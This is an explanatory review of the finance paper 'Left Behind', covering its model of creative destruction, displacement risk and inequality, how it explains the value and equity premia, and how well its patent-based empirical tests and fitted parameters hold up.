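# Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman's "Left Behind": creative destruction, displacement risk and inequality

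## What does "Left Behind" argue, and what does a reader need to know first?

"Left Behind: Creative Destruction, Inequality, and the Stock Market" is a financial economics paper about who gains when technology advances and how that affects share prices. It appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in March 2020. Its authors are Leonid Kogan of the MIT Sloan School of Management, Dimitris Papanikolaou of the Kellogg School of Management at Northwestern University and Noah Stoffman of the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University. Creative destruction, a term that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the process by which new technologies and firms reduce the value of existing ones. *Left Behind* models a whole economy in which part of the gain from that process goes to the people who have the new ideas, and nobody can buy a share of that part in advance.

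The losses can be large. In *Winners and Losers*, slides for a talk on an earlier version of the paper, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2017) point to the American railroads, which in 1900 made up more than half the value of all firms on the New York Stock Exchange. Passengers then switched to cars, and the railroads' share of the exchange's value fell from 23% in 1927 to 2% in 1975. A newer case is Uber, founded in 2009 and worth $41 billion by the end of 2014. Over roughly the same years, Medallion Financial, a listed company that lends against taxi licences, lost more than half its value relative to the NASDAQ index. Ordinary investors could easily buy shares in Medallion but not in Uber, which was still a private company.

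### The argument in six steps

1. Ideas are scarce, and they come from people. To start a new project a firm needs an idea for it, which the model calls a blueprint, and it has to get the blueprint from someone.
2. Those people keep much of what their ideas are worth. The model's word for them is inventors, and it covers far more than engineers: founders, key staff, executives and venture investors all count. So does anyone else who shares the value of a new project, except the holders of publicly traded securities.
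3. Nobody can sell a claim on ideas they have not yet had. A person's talent stays with the person, and outside investors cannot take possession of it. The market for ideas is therefore incomplete: a household can neither sell part of its own possible windfall nor buy part of anyone else's.
4. New capital makes old capital less valuable, because the two compete.
5. Most households therefore lose ground relative to a few. Everyone who owns shares bears some of the loss on old capital, while very few have the idea that pays. This is displacement risk, and it hurts more because people in the model also care about relative consumption, meaning their own consumption compared with the economy's average.
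6. Investors pay extra for stocks that rise when this happens, and so accept a lower average return on them.

The argument depends most on the third step, that households cannot trade claims on future ideas. If they could, they would pool their chances of profiting from those ideas, and a burst of innovation would leave nobody behind. Shares in innovative firms are only a partial substitute, because the firm must first pay the inventor. In the fitted model, inventors receive roughly three quarters of a new project's value, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

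### Two kinds of technical progress

The fourth step does not hold for every advance. Embodied progress raises output only through newly built capital. Computers are the clearest example. According to the slides, a Burroughs 205 cost $5.1 million in 1960, while a far more powerful IBM server cost about $5,000 half a century later, both in 2010 dollars. That improvement did not make the Burroughs any faster, so its owner had to buy a new machine to benefit.

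Disembodied progress makes labour more productive with all capital, old and new. The usual example is the learning curve, where a crew that has assembled a thousand engines assembles the next one more cheaply with the same building and tools. The owner of the building gains along with everyone else.

Embodied progress, the kind built into new machines, causes most of the displacement. An old machine still produces as much as before, but firms with new machines compete for the same workers, which raises wages and reduces the profit from the old machine. Real inventions are harder to classify as embodied or disembodied. Uber's drivers, for example, use ordinary cars, and the asset that lost value was the taxi licence. The distinction is still useful because it focuses attention on whether the owners of existing capital can use a given advance.

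### Returns, risk and bad times

Asset pricing starts from the fact that a dollar matters more to people when they are short of money. Suppose next year is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors give a dollar a weight of 1.2 in the bad year and 0.8 in the good year. An asset that pays $100 only in the bad year then costs $60 (0.5 × 1.2 × $100). Its average payoff is $50, so buyers lose 17% on average, but they accept this because it pays when they need money most, as fire insurance does. An asset that pays $100 only in the good year costs $40 and earns 25% on average. The weights 1.2 and 0.8 are the stochastic discount factor in this example. It is the weight investors put on a dollar in each possible future, and it is higher when they need money more.

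The stock market as a whole behaves more like the second asset. In the data that *Left Behind* sets out to match (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018 manuscript), $100 in a safe asset earned about $2 a year on average, and $100 in the stock market earned about $8.30. The gap of 6.3 percentage points is the equity premium. Standard models struggle to produce a gap that wide because total consumption is fairly smooth and shares don't look risky enough to justify such a high return. Displacement risk helps explain the gap. In the model, a burst of embodied progress at first lowers the total value of listed firms, because existing operations lose more than future projects gain. Shares therefore fall just when most households are losing ground.

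Creative destruction affects growth firms and value firms differently. The two can be told apart by Tobin's Q, which in the form used here is a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A software company with $10 billion of assets and a market value of $40 billion has a Q of 4. Its buyers are mostly paying for projects it has not started, so it is a growth firm. A pipeline company with the same assets and a market value of $9 billion has a Q of 0.9. It is a value firm because its worth comes from what it already runs.

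Value firms have earned investors more than growth firms. An investor with $100 in the tenth of firms with the lowest Q made about $6.50 a year more, on average, than one with $100 in the tenth with the highest. This value premium is as large as the equity premium, and it is a puzzle because growth firms look riskier. It is also puzzling that growth stocks tend to rise and fall together, even across industries, as do value stocks, in ways that have little to do with the market as a whole. The capital asset pricing model, the textbook account of risk and return, doesn't account for this, because in that model an asset's reward depends only on how strongly it moves with the market.

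"Left Behind" argues that growth stocks resemble an asset that pays off in a bad year. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013) proved this in *Technological Innovation*, the first version of the project, using a two-period model that can be solved by hand. Only old capital exists in the first period. In the second, newcomers arrive who own all the new capital, and old and new firms hire from the same pool of workers. Nobody knows beforehand how productive the new capital will be.

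As an illustration, suppose there is as much new capital as old, there are as many newcomers as incumbents, and labour receives two thirds of output. A unit of new capital is equally likely to do the work of 1.5 or 0.5 units of old capital. If it does the work of 1.5 units, old firms lose a fifth of their workers and their owners consume 14% less. If it does the work of 0.5 units, those owners consume 21% more. At the price they would pay for a very small claim on the new capital, the claim gains 29% in the first case and loses 39% in the second, an average loss of about 5%. A claim on old capital gains nearly 4% on average. The owners still want the new claim because it gains value when they are poorer.

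### Why one average household is not enough

Many models of asset prices contain a single representative household that consumes whatever the economy as a whole consumes. This simplification is harmless when people share their risks. But suppose 100 households each consume $50,000 a year, and a new technology raises one household's consumption by $1 million while lowering that of the other 99 by $5,000 each. Total consumption rises by about 10%, so in a model with a representative household this is a very good year, and a dollar received in it has a low weight. Yet 99 of the 100 households are poorer, and their consumption has fallen from the average to about 82% of it.

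If the 100 households could have agreed beforehand to split the million, each would have ended with $55,050, and the shortcut would have given the right answer. They cannot make that agreement, because of the third step above. Before the event, each household faces a small chance of a fortune and a large chance of a loss, and a cautious household dislikes that gamble even when its average outcome is a gain. George Constantinides and Darrell Duffie showed in 1996 that such risks, which people bear individually and cannot insure, affect asset prices. They took the size of the risk as given, whereas in "Left Behind" it grows and shrinks with the pace of technology.

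The example overstates the harm in one respect. In the simulations of Kogan and colleagues, the median household consumes more after an embodied advance, but its share of total wealth falls, so "behind" in the title is accurate. The household still counts the episode as a loss because the fitted model puts a heavy weight on relative consumption. A reader who doubts that people care so much about their neighbours' consumption could challenge the argument on this point.

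### From the young displacing the old to inequality among equals

The closest forerunner of "Left Behind" is *Displacement risk and asset returns* by Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in September 2012. It models an economy of overlapping generations in which innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and erodes the skills of older workers. The young, who arrive with the new technology, benefit. The old would like to insure themselves by buying a stake in the newcomers' gains, but they cannot sign contracts with people who are not yet born. In this model, displacement risk already accounts for a high equity premium, a value premium and the tendency of growth stocks to move together. Gârleanu and colleagues judged the size of this risk by comparing the consumption of households born at different times.

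Much of that design survives in the working paper of January 2013, "Technological Innovation: Winners and Losers". In that version, embodied progress shifts wealth from existing shareholders to workers, whose wages rise, and to new generations, who bring the blueprints with them. The revision of May 2015 kept the working paper's number and its 2013 date but had a new title and a different mechanism. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013), in *Winners and Losers*, now place the failure of insurance among households alive at the same time. Any of them might have the next valuable idea, but none can sell a claim on it.

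The change addresses inequality within generations, which the 2012 model leaves out. In that model, everyone born at the same time consumes the same amount, so only date of birth separates winners from losers. But Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman point out in the October 2017 revision of *Winners and Losers* that incomes differ far more within a generation than between generations, and that most of the rise in American income inequality from 1978 to 2012 took place within generations. The 2012 model cannot match these figures. The newer model allows for differences within a generation, so it can be tested against them.

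"Left Behind" also changes how firms are modelled. They invest, build up capital and move between having many prospects and having few, which gives the model a realistic spread of growth and value firms to compare with the data. All these changes require simplifying assumptions. The oddest is that a household that has an idea receives blueprints in proportion to its existing wealth, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

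The paper had its present title by November 2018. After it was published, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman issued a short correction, *Erratum for "Left Behind"* (2020), to fix an error that a reader had spotted in one equation. They find that the error makes little difference to the results.

### A paper about shareholders

"Left Behind" is narrower in one respect than the 2012 paper, in which older workers lose from progress. In the 2020 model, all labour is identical and moves freely between old and new capital, so workers gain from both kinds of progress, immediately if it is disembodied and gradually if it is embodied. The 2017 slides call this feature "clearly unrealistic", and the erratum calls freely moving labour a strong assumption.

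It also weakens the argument, because if wages rise whenever old capital loses value, a household that lives on both wages and shares is partly protected from displacement. In the fitted version of the model, most workers therefore spend their wages as they arrive and own no shares unless they have a valuable idea themselves. This roughly matches the United States, where the fifth of households with the most assets has held more than 98% of all stocks. The households that fall behind in this version are mainly existing shareholders who did not have the winning idea, and the returns the model explains are the ones that compensate them. Lost jobs and wage cuts appear only in separate work, such as *Winners and Losers: Competition, Creative Destruction, and Labor Income Risk*, which uses administrative records of American workers' earnings.

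## Why do shareholders not get all the gains from innovation, and how does that affect stock prices?

In the fitted model, about one household in 770 has a valuable idea in a given year. The household cannot put the idea into practice alone, so it sells the blueprint to a firm that it meets by chance. Some firms meet inventors often and others rarely. A firm switches between these two states at random, regardless of what it did in the past.

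The firm then decides how much to build. It cannot enlarge the project or recover the money later, and doubling the spending less than doubles the capacity. The project always uses the technology available when it started. Its net value, ν (nu), is what its future profits are worth today minus the cost of building it. The inventor receives a share η (eta) of ν, and the firm's shareholders get the rest.

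At the fitted values, a firm spends about $45 million to build a project whose future profits are worth $100 million today, so ν is about $55 million. The inventor gets about $42 million of that and the shareholders about $13 million. The new project will also compete with older projects that the shareholders own, and the inventor does not compensate them for the profits they lose.

### Why nobody can sell next year's idea

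Someone who already has an idea can sell it, for instance by founding a startup and selling shares in it. But households cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet, because the model has no contract that pays out when a particular household has an idea. This is the only contract the model leaves out. Households can trade claims on the pace of either kind of technical progress, each firm's productivity and its luck in finding blueprints, and their own future wages.

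Kogan and colleagues defend this gap by citing two papers on human capital, meaning a person's skill and knowledge. Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, studied an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money. She cannot commit to staying with the project, which limits how much she can credibly promise to repay. Bolton, Wang and Yang (2015), in *Optimal Contracting, Corporate Finance, and Valuation with Inalienable Human Capital*, extended the reasoning to risk. Their entrepreneur bears too much of the risk specific to her own venture and too little of the risk that everyone shares.

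The freedom to leave also gives inventors bargaining power once they have an idea. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) describe the case of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi in *Online Appendix to Winners and Losers*. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous pay package for himself, and American fund managers who controlled 30% of the shares voted it down. He left with his brother and several senior executives, and their new agency soon won some of the old firm's most important accounts. Employees also take ideas with them. In a 1999 book on new businesses, Bhide reported that 71% of the founders of companies on a list of fast-growing American firms had copied or adapted an idea from an earlier job.

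The theory supports assuming a restricted market more directly than assuming no market at all. Hart and Moore derive a limit, above zero, on what an entrepreneur can promise. Their entrepreneur also already has a project, whereas "Left Behind" models people who have no idea yet and mostly never will. But a market in such people's future ideas would probably work even worse. Anyone who had sold most of the income from their future ideas would have little reason to develop them, and could pass a good one to a friend. Treating the market as absent is therefore a fairly mild exaggeration.

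### A household's share of total wealth

Total wealth W in the model has three parts: V, the value of all existing projects; G, the shareholders' part of the value of future projects; and H, the value of future wages. Let w be one household's share of W. In the basic version, where everyone owns shares, all households hold the same mix of assets and consume the same fraction of their wealth, so w is also the household's share of total consumption. With the correction that Kogan and colleagues published in 2020, the share changes over a short time dt as follows:

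dw/w = δ(1 − H/W) dt + s(dN/μ − dt), where s = λην/W

- **s** is the fraction of all wealth that goes to inventors in a year. It is the yearly flow of new blueprints, λ, times the inventor's payment for each, ην, divided by total wealth.
- **−s dt** is the household's steady loss. Everyone owns shares in all firms, so everyone helps to pay for the blueprints.
- **s dN/μ** is the windfall. dN equals 1 at the moment the household has an idea and 0 otherwise, and μ is its chance of having one in a year.
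- **δ(1 − H/W) dt** is the effect of births and deaths. A fraction δ of households, one in 40, dies each year, and newborn households replace them. The financial assets of the dead go to the survivors, whose shares grow.

The correction changes the term for births and deaths. The published equation used δ dt, which assumes that newborn households bring no wealth with them, but they bring their future wages, which are part of W. If future wages made up 60% of total wealth, births and deaths would raise the survivors' shares of total wealth by 1% a year, instead of the 2.5% that the published equation gives. The corrected term also adds a little to displacement. After an embodied advance, future wages make up more of total wealth, so newborn households bring in more and the survivors' shares grow more slowly. Kogan and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because most households in the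 fitted model own no stock, which reduces the effect.

A simplified example shows how uneven the results are. It leaves out births, deaths and households without shares, and assumes that 0.13% of households have an idea each year, as in the fitted model. The payments to inventors are illustrative.

| | Inventors get 0.5% of wealth a year | Inventors get 1% of wealth a year |
|---|---|---|
| An innovator's share is multiplied by | 4.8 | 8.7 |
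| Share after 40 years, for the 95% who never innovate | 82% of the starting share | 67% of the starting share |
| Average share after 40 years, for the 5% who do | 4.4 times the starting share | 7.2 times the starting share |
| Average share of all households | unchanged | unchanged |

Faster innovation therefore leaves the average share unchanged but spreads the outcomes further apart, which clearly makes a cautious household worse off. A household with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 10, where 0 means indifference to risk, would give up only about 0.014% of its wealth a year for its chance of having an idea, yet the payments to inventors cost it 0.5%. When the payments double, so does the cost, but the chance is still worth about 0.014%, because such a household cares very little whether a rare prize multiplies its wealth by five or by nine. The online appendix explains that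 this is why households in the model choose their investments almost as if they would never have an idea themselves.

The windfall from an idea is proportional to the household's existing wealth, so a household with $10 million receives a hundred times as much as one with $100,000. This keeps the model solvable because rich and poor households then face the same decision on different scales, and the distribution of wealth has no effect on prices. Kogan and colleagues add that the assumption probably makes their results weaker. If every inventor received the same amount, a windfall would matter less to the rich, who would then be more exposed to displacement. They did not solve that version of the model, so this is a conjecture. The assumption would make the results stronger if windfalls actually rose more than in proportion to wealth.

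### Consuming more and falling behind

To weigh a household's higher consumption against its smaller share, the model measures well-being by this bundle, in which C is the household's own consumption and C̄ is the average:

C^(1−h) × (C/C̄)^h

The weight h is about 0.84 in the fitted model. At h = 0, only the household's own consumption would matter, and at h = 1, only its consumption relative to the average. Since C is the household's share times total consumption, growth in total consumption has a weight of only 0.16 in the bundle, while a change in the household's share has a weight of 1.

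Suppose an embodied advance eventually raises average consumption by 4% and lowers the median household's share by 1%. That household consumes about 3% more, but its bundle is about 0.4% smaller. The simulations show the same pattern, except that median consumption dips briefly before it rises. A disembodied advance barely changes the shares, so the bundle grows.

Such a high weight needs a good defence, and Kogan and colleagues offer several arguments, including one based on surveys of happiness. Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that richer people within a country report being happier, but average happiness does not seem to rise as the country grows richer. Erzo Luttmer's 2005 estimates even imply that the income of other households in the same metropolitan area matters more for happiness than a household's own. But these surveys compare people with their neighbours, whereas the households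 in the model compare themselves with the whole economy. It is also unclear how well answers about happiness predict what people will pay for a share.

Other explanations of why people care about relative wealth don't rely on envy. Some goods, such as land or places at good schools, are in fixed supply, so how much of them a household can get depends on its wealth relative to everyone else's. When others grow richer, they bid up the price and the household can afford less. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, in *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, reach a similar result in a model where people care only about their own consumption. People in the model still come to care about their contemporaries' wealth because they will later compete with them for investment opportunities.

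The scarce-goods argument gives a sound reason for h to be above zero, but hardly for it to be 0.84. In the version that Kogan and colleagues sketch, h equals the share of a household's budget spent on goods in fixed supply, and few households spend close to 84% of their budget on land and schooling.

### How each kind of advance moves share prices

Kogan and colleagues traced an advance of typical size, one standard deviation, through the fitted model for each kind of progress.

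| | Disembodied advance | Embodied advance |
|---|---|---|
| Output and wages | rise at once | no change at first, then rise |
| Total consumption | rises at once | dips, then rises |
| Payouts to shareholders | rise | fall at first, then rise |
| Existing projects (V) | gain value | lose value at first |
| Shareholders' part of future projects (G) | gains value | gains value |
| All listed firms (V + G) | gain value | lose value at first |
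| Inventors' part of total wealth (s) | rises slightly | rises sharply |

In the disembodied column, if every worker becomes 10% more productive, output, wages and the profits of old projects all rise by nearly 6% at the fitted values, even before anyone builds anything new.

At first, an embodied advance changes only which projects are worth building. Suppose that after some years new projects have raised the economy's effective capital by 10%. They draw workers from the old projects, which lose about 9% of their staff. Wages rise by about 4%, and the profit on each old project falls by about 5%. Investors expect this, so V falls as soon as the advance arrives.

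Firms that are about to build have better prospects, so G rises, but by less than V falls. At first, firms have to spend more on new capital and blueprints while output is still the same, so they cut payouts to shareholders. Part of the later growth goes to workers as higher wages. The prospect of faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

When Kogan and colleagues set the inventors' share, η, to zero and refitted the other parameters, the market still fell about as much after an embodied advance. A high η matters mainly because it determines who receives the gains, and therefore how unequal households become.

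There is good evidence that new capital is better than old. Kogan and colleagues cite a study of American manufacturing in which plants opened in 1992 started out 50% more productive than plants opened in 1967 had, after allowing for differences in industry and inputs. The assumption that labour moves freely between old and new capital is much harder to defend. In the online appendix, Kogan and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the basic version of the model understate the risk that shareholders face, because rising wages partly protect shareholders who also work.

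The same assumption also produces the losses on old capital. All projects in the model make the same product, so an old project cannot lose customers to a better one. It can only lose workers or pay more to keep them. Taxi licences, by contrast, lost value mainly because passengers left. A more realistic model would have to add competition for customers and make workers less mobile, and the net effect on share prices is hard to guess.

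### Why investors accept low returns on growth stocks

A firm's share of total profits depends on its share of the economy's capital. Much like a household's share of wealth, a firm's share of capital shrinks steadily as other firms build new projects and jumps when the firm gets a blueprint. To keep its share, a firm must receive blueprints in proportion to its size, and it loses more by receiving fewer when new projects are especially valuable.

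Kogan and colleagues compare a growth firm of half the average size that often meets inventors with a value firm of twice the average size that rarely does. After an embodied advance, the growth firm invests more and its profits and share price rise, while the value firm has little to invest in and its profits and share price fall. After a disembodied advance, both firms gain, but the growth firm gains more. If disembodied progress were the only risk, growth stocks would therefore be riskier than value stocks and should earn more.

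Growth stocks earn less than value stocks because embodied progress affects returns more than disembodied progress does. In the fitted model, a stock that rose by 1% with every 1% of disembodied progress, and did not respond to embodied progress, would return about 2.7 percentage points a year more than a safe asset. A stock that responded only to embodied progress, also one for one, would return about 7.8 points less than the safe asset, because it would pay off when most households are falling behind. Value stocks lag growth stocks by about 0.88% for every 1% of embodied progress, and investors are compensated for this with 6.8 points a year of extra return. Value stocks also lag by about 0.18% for every 1% of disembodied progress, which lowers the extra return by 0.5 points. The difference, 6.3 points a year, is the model's value premium.

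The same calculation for the market as a whole gives 3.5 points for disembodied progress and 5.1 for embodied progress. The total of 8.6 is well above the 6.7 points in the simulations because the calculation leaves out how risks and their prices move together over time. Even so, it suggests that fear of displacement accounts for a large part of the model's equity premium.

In Papanikolaou's 2011 model, investors accept low returns on assets that gain from embodied progress, meaning advances built into new capital goods. The model has a single representative household, and its result requires total consumption to fall when the advance arrives. The evidence for such a fall is mixed. In "Left Behind", investors accept low returns on these assets mainly because the gains from innovation are divided unequally, so investors can fear an advance even if it makes the economy richer.

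Households as a group cannot become safer by buying more growth stocks. All shareholders in the model want the same protection, so none will sell it to the others, and they all hold the same portfolio, including value stocks. Their demand for insurance only raises the price of growth stocks until the return is too low for them to want more. The same reasoning applies to any asset that is as useful with new capital as with old. Kogan and colleagues give the example of land, which their model implies should also earn a lower average return.

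## How well do the data support the model?

Economists can't directly observe how much of a new project's value goes to inventors, or how much weight households put on relative consumption, so Kogan and colleagues inferred these values from things that can be measured. They set two of the model's 21 parameters separately, the death rate and a household's chance of having an idea, and chose the other 19 to make simulated data match 24 statistics about the American economy. For each candidate set of values, they simulated 100 histories of an economy with 1,000 firms, week by week. A search algorithm looked for the set whose results had the smallest percentage differences from the real statistics.

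The facts include the growth and volatility of consumption, the volatility of investment, the average returns on stocks and safe assets, the value premium, and how widely Tobin's Q and profitability vary among firms. These facts come from different periods. The consumption data start in 1834 and the stock market data in 1870, the value premium covers 1936 to 2010, and the data on shareholders' consumption cover only 1980 to 2002.

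### How close the fit is

In the 2020 erratum, Kogan and colleagues set the data beside the published results and the corrected ones.

| | Data | Model, as published | Model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value premium | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Equity premium | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Average return on a safe asset | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Volatility of the market's return | 18.5% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
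| Volatility of value stocks' return minus growth stocks' | 24.3% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| Volatility of consumption growth | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Volatility of investment growth | 13.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The model's value premium is slightly too low as published and slightly too high after the correction. Neither miss means much, because chance alone moves the premium far more. It lies between 3.0% and 10.1% in nine out of ten corrected simulations. Kogan and colleagues kept the old parameter values when they made the correction, so re-estimating them might improve the fit. They write that the correction affects only the value premium, but in their table the safe return rises too.

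A more serious problem is that simulated shares earn about the right average return but fluctuate only about two thirds as much as real ones. Shareholders in the model therefore get 0.48 points of extra return for each point of volatility, against 0.34 in the data, so the model matches the equity premium partly by making investors demand too much return for risk. The match also relies on Kogan and colleagues multiplying returns by 2.5 to mimic the effect of debt, since firms in the model don't borrow. Without that step, the equity premium in their November 2018 manuscript would be about 2.7 points instead of 6.7.

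The model has 19 adjustable parameters and is fitted to 24 targets, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself. Better tests are whether the fitted values are believable, whether the model needs its unusual assumptions, and whether it predicts facts not used in the fitting.

### Are the fitted values believable?

These estimates come from the November 2018 manuscript, whose fit differs slightly from the published one.

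| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors' share of a project's value | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Weight on relative consumption | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Relative risk aversion | 57 | 41 |

The range within two standard errors of the estimated inventors' share covers every possible value from 0 to 1. Kogan and colleagues support their high estimate with evidence from other markets. When one company buys another, most of the gain goes to the acquired company's owners. Venture capital firms add a lot of value to startups, but investors in their funds capture almost none of it. These findings make a large inventors' share plausible, but they don't measure it.

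The weight on relative consumption looks much more precise, but that precision comes from stock returns rather than from evidence about what people care about. A higher weight raises the value premium and lowers the equity premium, so the gap between the two determines the estimate. If value stocks earn more for a reason the model leaves out, the estimated weight will reflect that effect too and be wrong.

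A risk aversion of 57 is far above 10, a conventional upper limit in this field. A household with a coefficient of 57 would give up about 8.9% of its wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower its wealth by 10%. Risks that hit everyone alike leave relative consumption unchanged, so the effective coefficient for those risks is lower, at 1 + (57 − 1) × (1 − 0.84), or about 10. But displacement changes relative consumption, so the implausibly high figure applies to the main risk the paper studies.

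### What happens when an assumption goes?

In the online appendix of October 2018, Kogan and colleagues removed or restricted one assumption at a time and re-estimated the model each time, so the other parameters could adjust.

| Version of the model | Value premium | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Full model | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| No embodied progress | −1.0% | 5.3% |
| No concern for relative consumption | 1.4% | 8.1% |
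| Inventors get nothing | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Inventors get at most 30% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| All households own shares | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Risk aversion of at most 10 | 5.0% | 3.9% |

Embodied progress and concern for relative consumption are both essential to the model's account of the value premium. Without embodied progress, growth stocks in the model earn more than value stocks, the opposite of what happened. If investors don't care about relative consumption, they fear displacement too little to pay much for protection against it.

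More surprisingly, about half of the value premium survives when inventors get nothing, even though the incomplete market for ideas then no longer matters. It survives because shareholders compare themselves with everyone, including workers who own no shares. After an embodied advance, shareholders' consumption falls relative to workers', even though shareholders keep all the profit from new ideas. Kogan and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the model's simplified labour market. They also reject this version of the model because it gives shareholders only 32% of total consumption, against 43% in the data.

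Capping the inventors' share at 30% barely worsens the overall fit, though risk aversion then rises to 83. The stock return data therefore support a model in which inventors keep some share, but they aren't enough to distinguish a share of 30% from one of 77%.

Capping risk aversion at 10 leaves a value premium of 5.0% and seems to answer the main objection, that the model's households are implausibly afraid of risk, but it makes them implausibly indifferent to general prosperity. The weight on relative consumption rises to 0.99, so doubling everybody's consumption would enlarge the bundle that households care about by only 0.7%. The equity premium also becomes much too small.

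### Putting a price on new ideas

To test the mechanism more directly, Kogan and colleagues needed a yearly measure of the value of new ideas. They used patents as the real-world counterpart of the model's blueprints. The method comes from *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, a 2017 paper by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues. It combines patents issued to American firms between 1926 and 2010 with the stock market's response to news about them.

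"Left Behind" uses a simplified version. The American patent office issues patents on Tuesdays. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion receives two patents, and its shares rise by 1.5% from Tuesday to Thursday while the market rises by 0.5%. The extra 1% is worth $100 million, so each patent counts as $50 million. If the firm does worse than the market, its patents count as zero. Adding up the values of all patents issued in a year and dividing by the value of the stock market gives the rate of innovation. It is high in the 1930s, in the 1960s and early 1970s, and in the 1990s and 2000s, which fits the usual account of American technological history.

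The patent values have some independent support. Kogan and colleagues found that patents with higher values later attract more citations. In the 2012 working paper, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues reported that the values track firms' growth considerably better than citation-weighted patent counts.

The measure still misses a lot, including private firms and unpatented inventions. It also understates a patent's value because investors partly expect the patent. If they gave an application a 45% chance of success, the share price already included 45% of the value before the patent was granted. The measure also counts bad weeks as zero, so random price movements add to the total. Kogan and colleagues apply the same formula to their simulated data, but this deals with the problem only if simulated share prices are about as noisy as real ones.

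A deeper problem is that the data don't include inventors' gains, on which the whole argument depends. A rise in the share price measures what shareholders gain after the firm has paid its inventors. It tracks the inventors' gains only if shareholders and inventors always split the value in the same proportions, as the model assumes.

### Innovation, stock returns and profits

The model predicts that value stocks will lag growth stocks when innovation speeds up. In US data from 1933 to 2008, the correlation between changes in the patent measure and the return on value stocks relative to growth stocks is −0.34 over one year and −0.52 over three, compared with −0.34 and −0.49 in the model. Kogan and colleagues did not fit the model to these figures, so the close match is one of its best results.

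The test is less independent than it looks, however, because the measure itself depends on share prices. It multiplies price jumps by the market value of patenting firms, and growth firms produce more patent value for their size than value firms do. If growth stocks become expensive for any reason, the measure will tend to rise. A link with investment, which depends less on share prices, exists but is weaker than the model predicts, with a one-year correlation of 0.30 in the data and 0.72 in the model.

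The model also reproduces the capital asset pricing model's failure to explain the value premium. The model does less well on shareholders' consumption, whose correlation with the market's return is 0.71 in the model and 0.21 in the data.

Kogan and colleagues also tested the model on profits instead of stock returns. They split each industry at the median Q into value firms (low Q) and growth firms (high Q), then measured how profits changed after other firms in the industry obtained valuable patents. Value firms lost slightly more than the model predicts after one year, but only about 60% of the predicted amount after five. Growth firms lost about a third as much as value firms after one year and just over a quarter as much after five, whereas in the model they eventually gain a little. So the evidence supports the claim that rivals' innovation hurts value firms more, but not the claim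 that growth firms benefit. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the data may miss the smallest growth firms and drop firms that fail.

### Innovation and inequality

The November 2018 manuscript compares the shares of the richest households in the model and in the United States.

| | Wealth: model | Wealth: data | Income: model | Income: data | Consumption: model | Consumption: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
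| Top 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Top 0.5% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Top 1% | 36.5% | 32.6% | 15.6% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 4.2% |

The income columns are weak evidence for the model, because Kogan and colleagues set a household's chance of having an idea so that the model would match top incomes. They write in one place that they matched the income share of the top 0.1%, and elsewhere that they matched the share of the top 1%. They probably used the top 0.1%, since the model and the data agree exactly on its share, at 5.6%. The wealth columns are a better test, and the model fits them well.

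The model fits consumption badly. Its top 1% account for four times as large a share of total consumption as in the data. Part of the gap arises because the survey behind the data includes too few rich households, and part because shareholders' consumption in the model is always exactly as unequal as their wealth. The misfit is awkward for a theory in which the fear of falling behind in consumption drives stock prices.

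Kogan and colleagues then tested whether inequality grows when innovation speeds up. They looked at the share of the top 1%'s income that goes to the top 0.1%. After a rise of one standard deviation in the patent measure, that share grows by about 5% over ten years, close to the 6% in the model. The model predicts an immediate increase, but the increase in the data becomes statistically significant only after more than three years. Average consumption also rises relative to the median shareholder's, as the model predicts, though those data begin only in 1982.

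None of this shows that innovation caused the inequality. The income data include capital gains, so a boom in technology shares could raise both the value of patents and the incomes of people who already owned the shares. Separating the two explanations would require data on who received the income and whether they had contributed the ideas behind the patents.

### A closer look at displaced firms

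A later paper, *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024, last revised in May 2026), offers much more detail on firms. It estimates how exposed each listed American firm was to other firms' innovations between 1997 and 2019. A language model summarises five years of each firm's patents and, separately, the technologies described in its annual reports. Software then scores how closely each firm's technologies resemble every other firm's patents. A firm's exposure is the sum of those scores, with more weight on innovators whose patents are worth more relative to their assets. Kodak, for example, was among the most exposed fifth of consumer-goods firms in the years before its 2012 bankruptcy.

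Firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher saw their profits grow about 11 percentage points less over the next year and 29 points less over five years, measured in logarithms. Average growth over those periods was 3.3% and 15.3%. But one standard deviation is a very large difference in exposure, since the middle half of firms within a typical industry and year span only about 0.23 standard deviations. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range implies profit growth about 2.4 points lower over one year and 6.7 points lower over five, which is still substantial.

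Kakhbod and colleagues tested whether the pattern merely reflects lasting differences between firms. Exposure measured three or five years earlier predicts profits much less well than current exposure, so timing seems to matter. Reverse causation is harder to exclude. Exposed firms tend to sell products for which demand is already weak. The regressions control for the sales growth of similar firms, but this is unlikely to capture all of that weakness.

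In "Left Behind", new projects hurt old ones only by competing for workers. Kakhbod and colleagues also allow for rivals taking customers. Exposed firms later report both tighter markets for specialist workers and a greater risk that their products will become obsolete. But exposure through production methods and exposure through products are so closely correlated that Kakhbod and colleagues can't tell which does more damage to profits.

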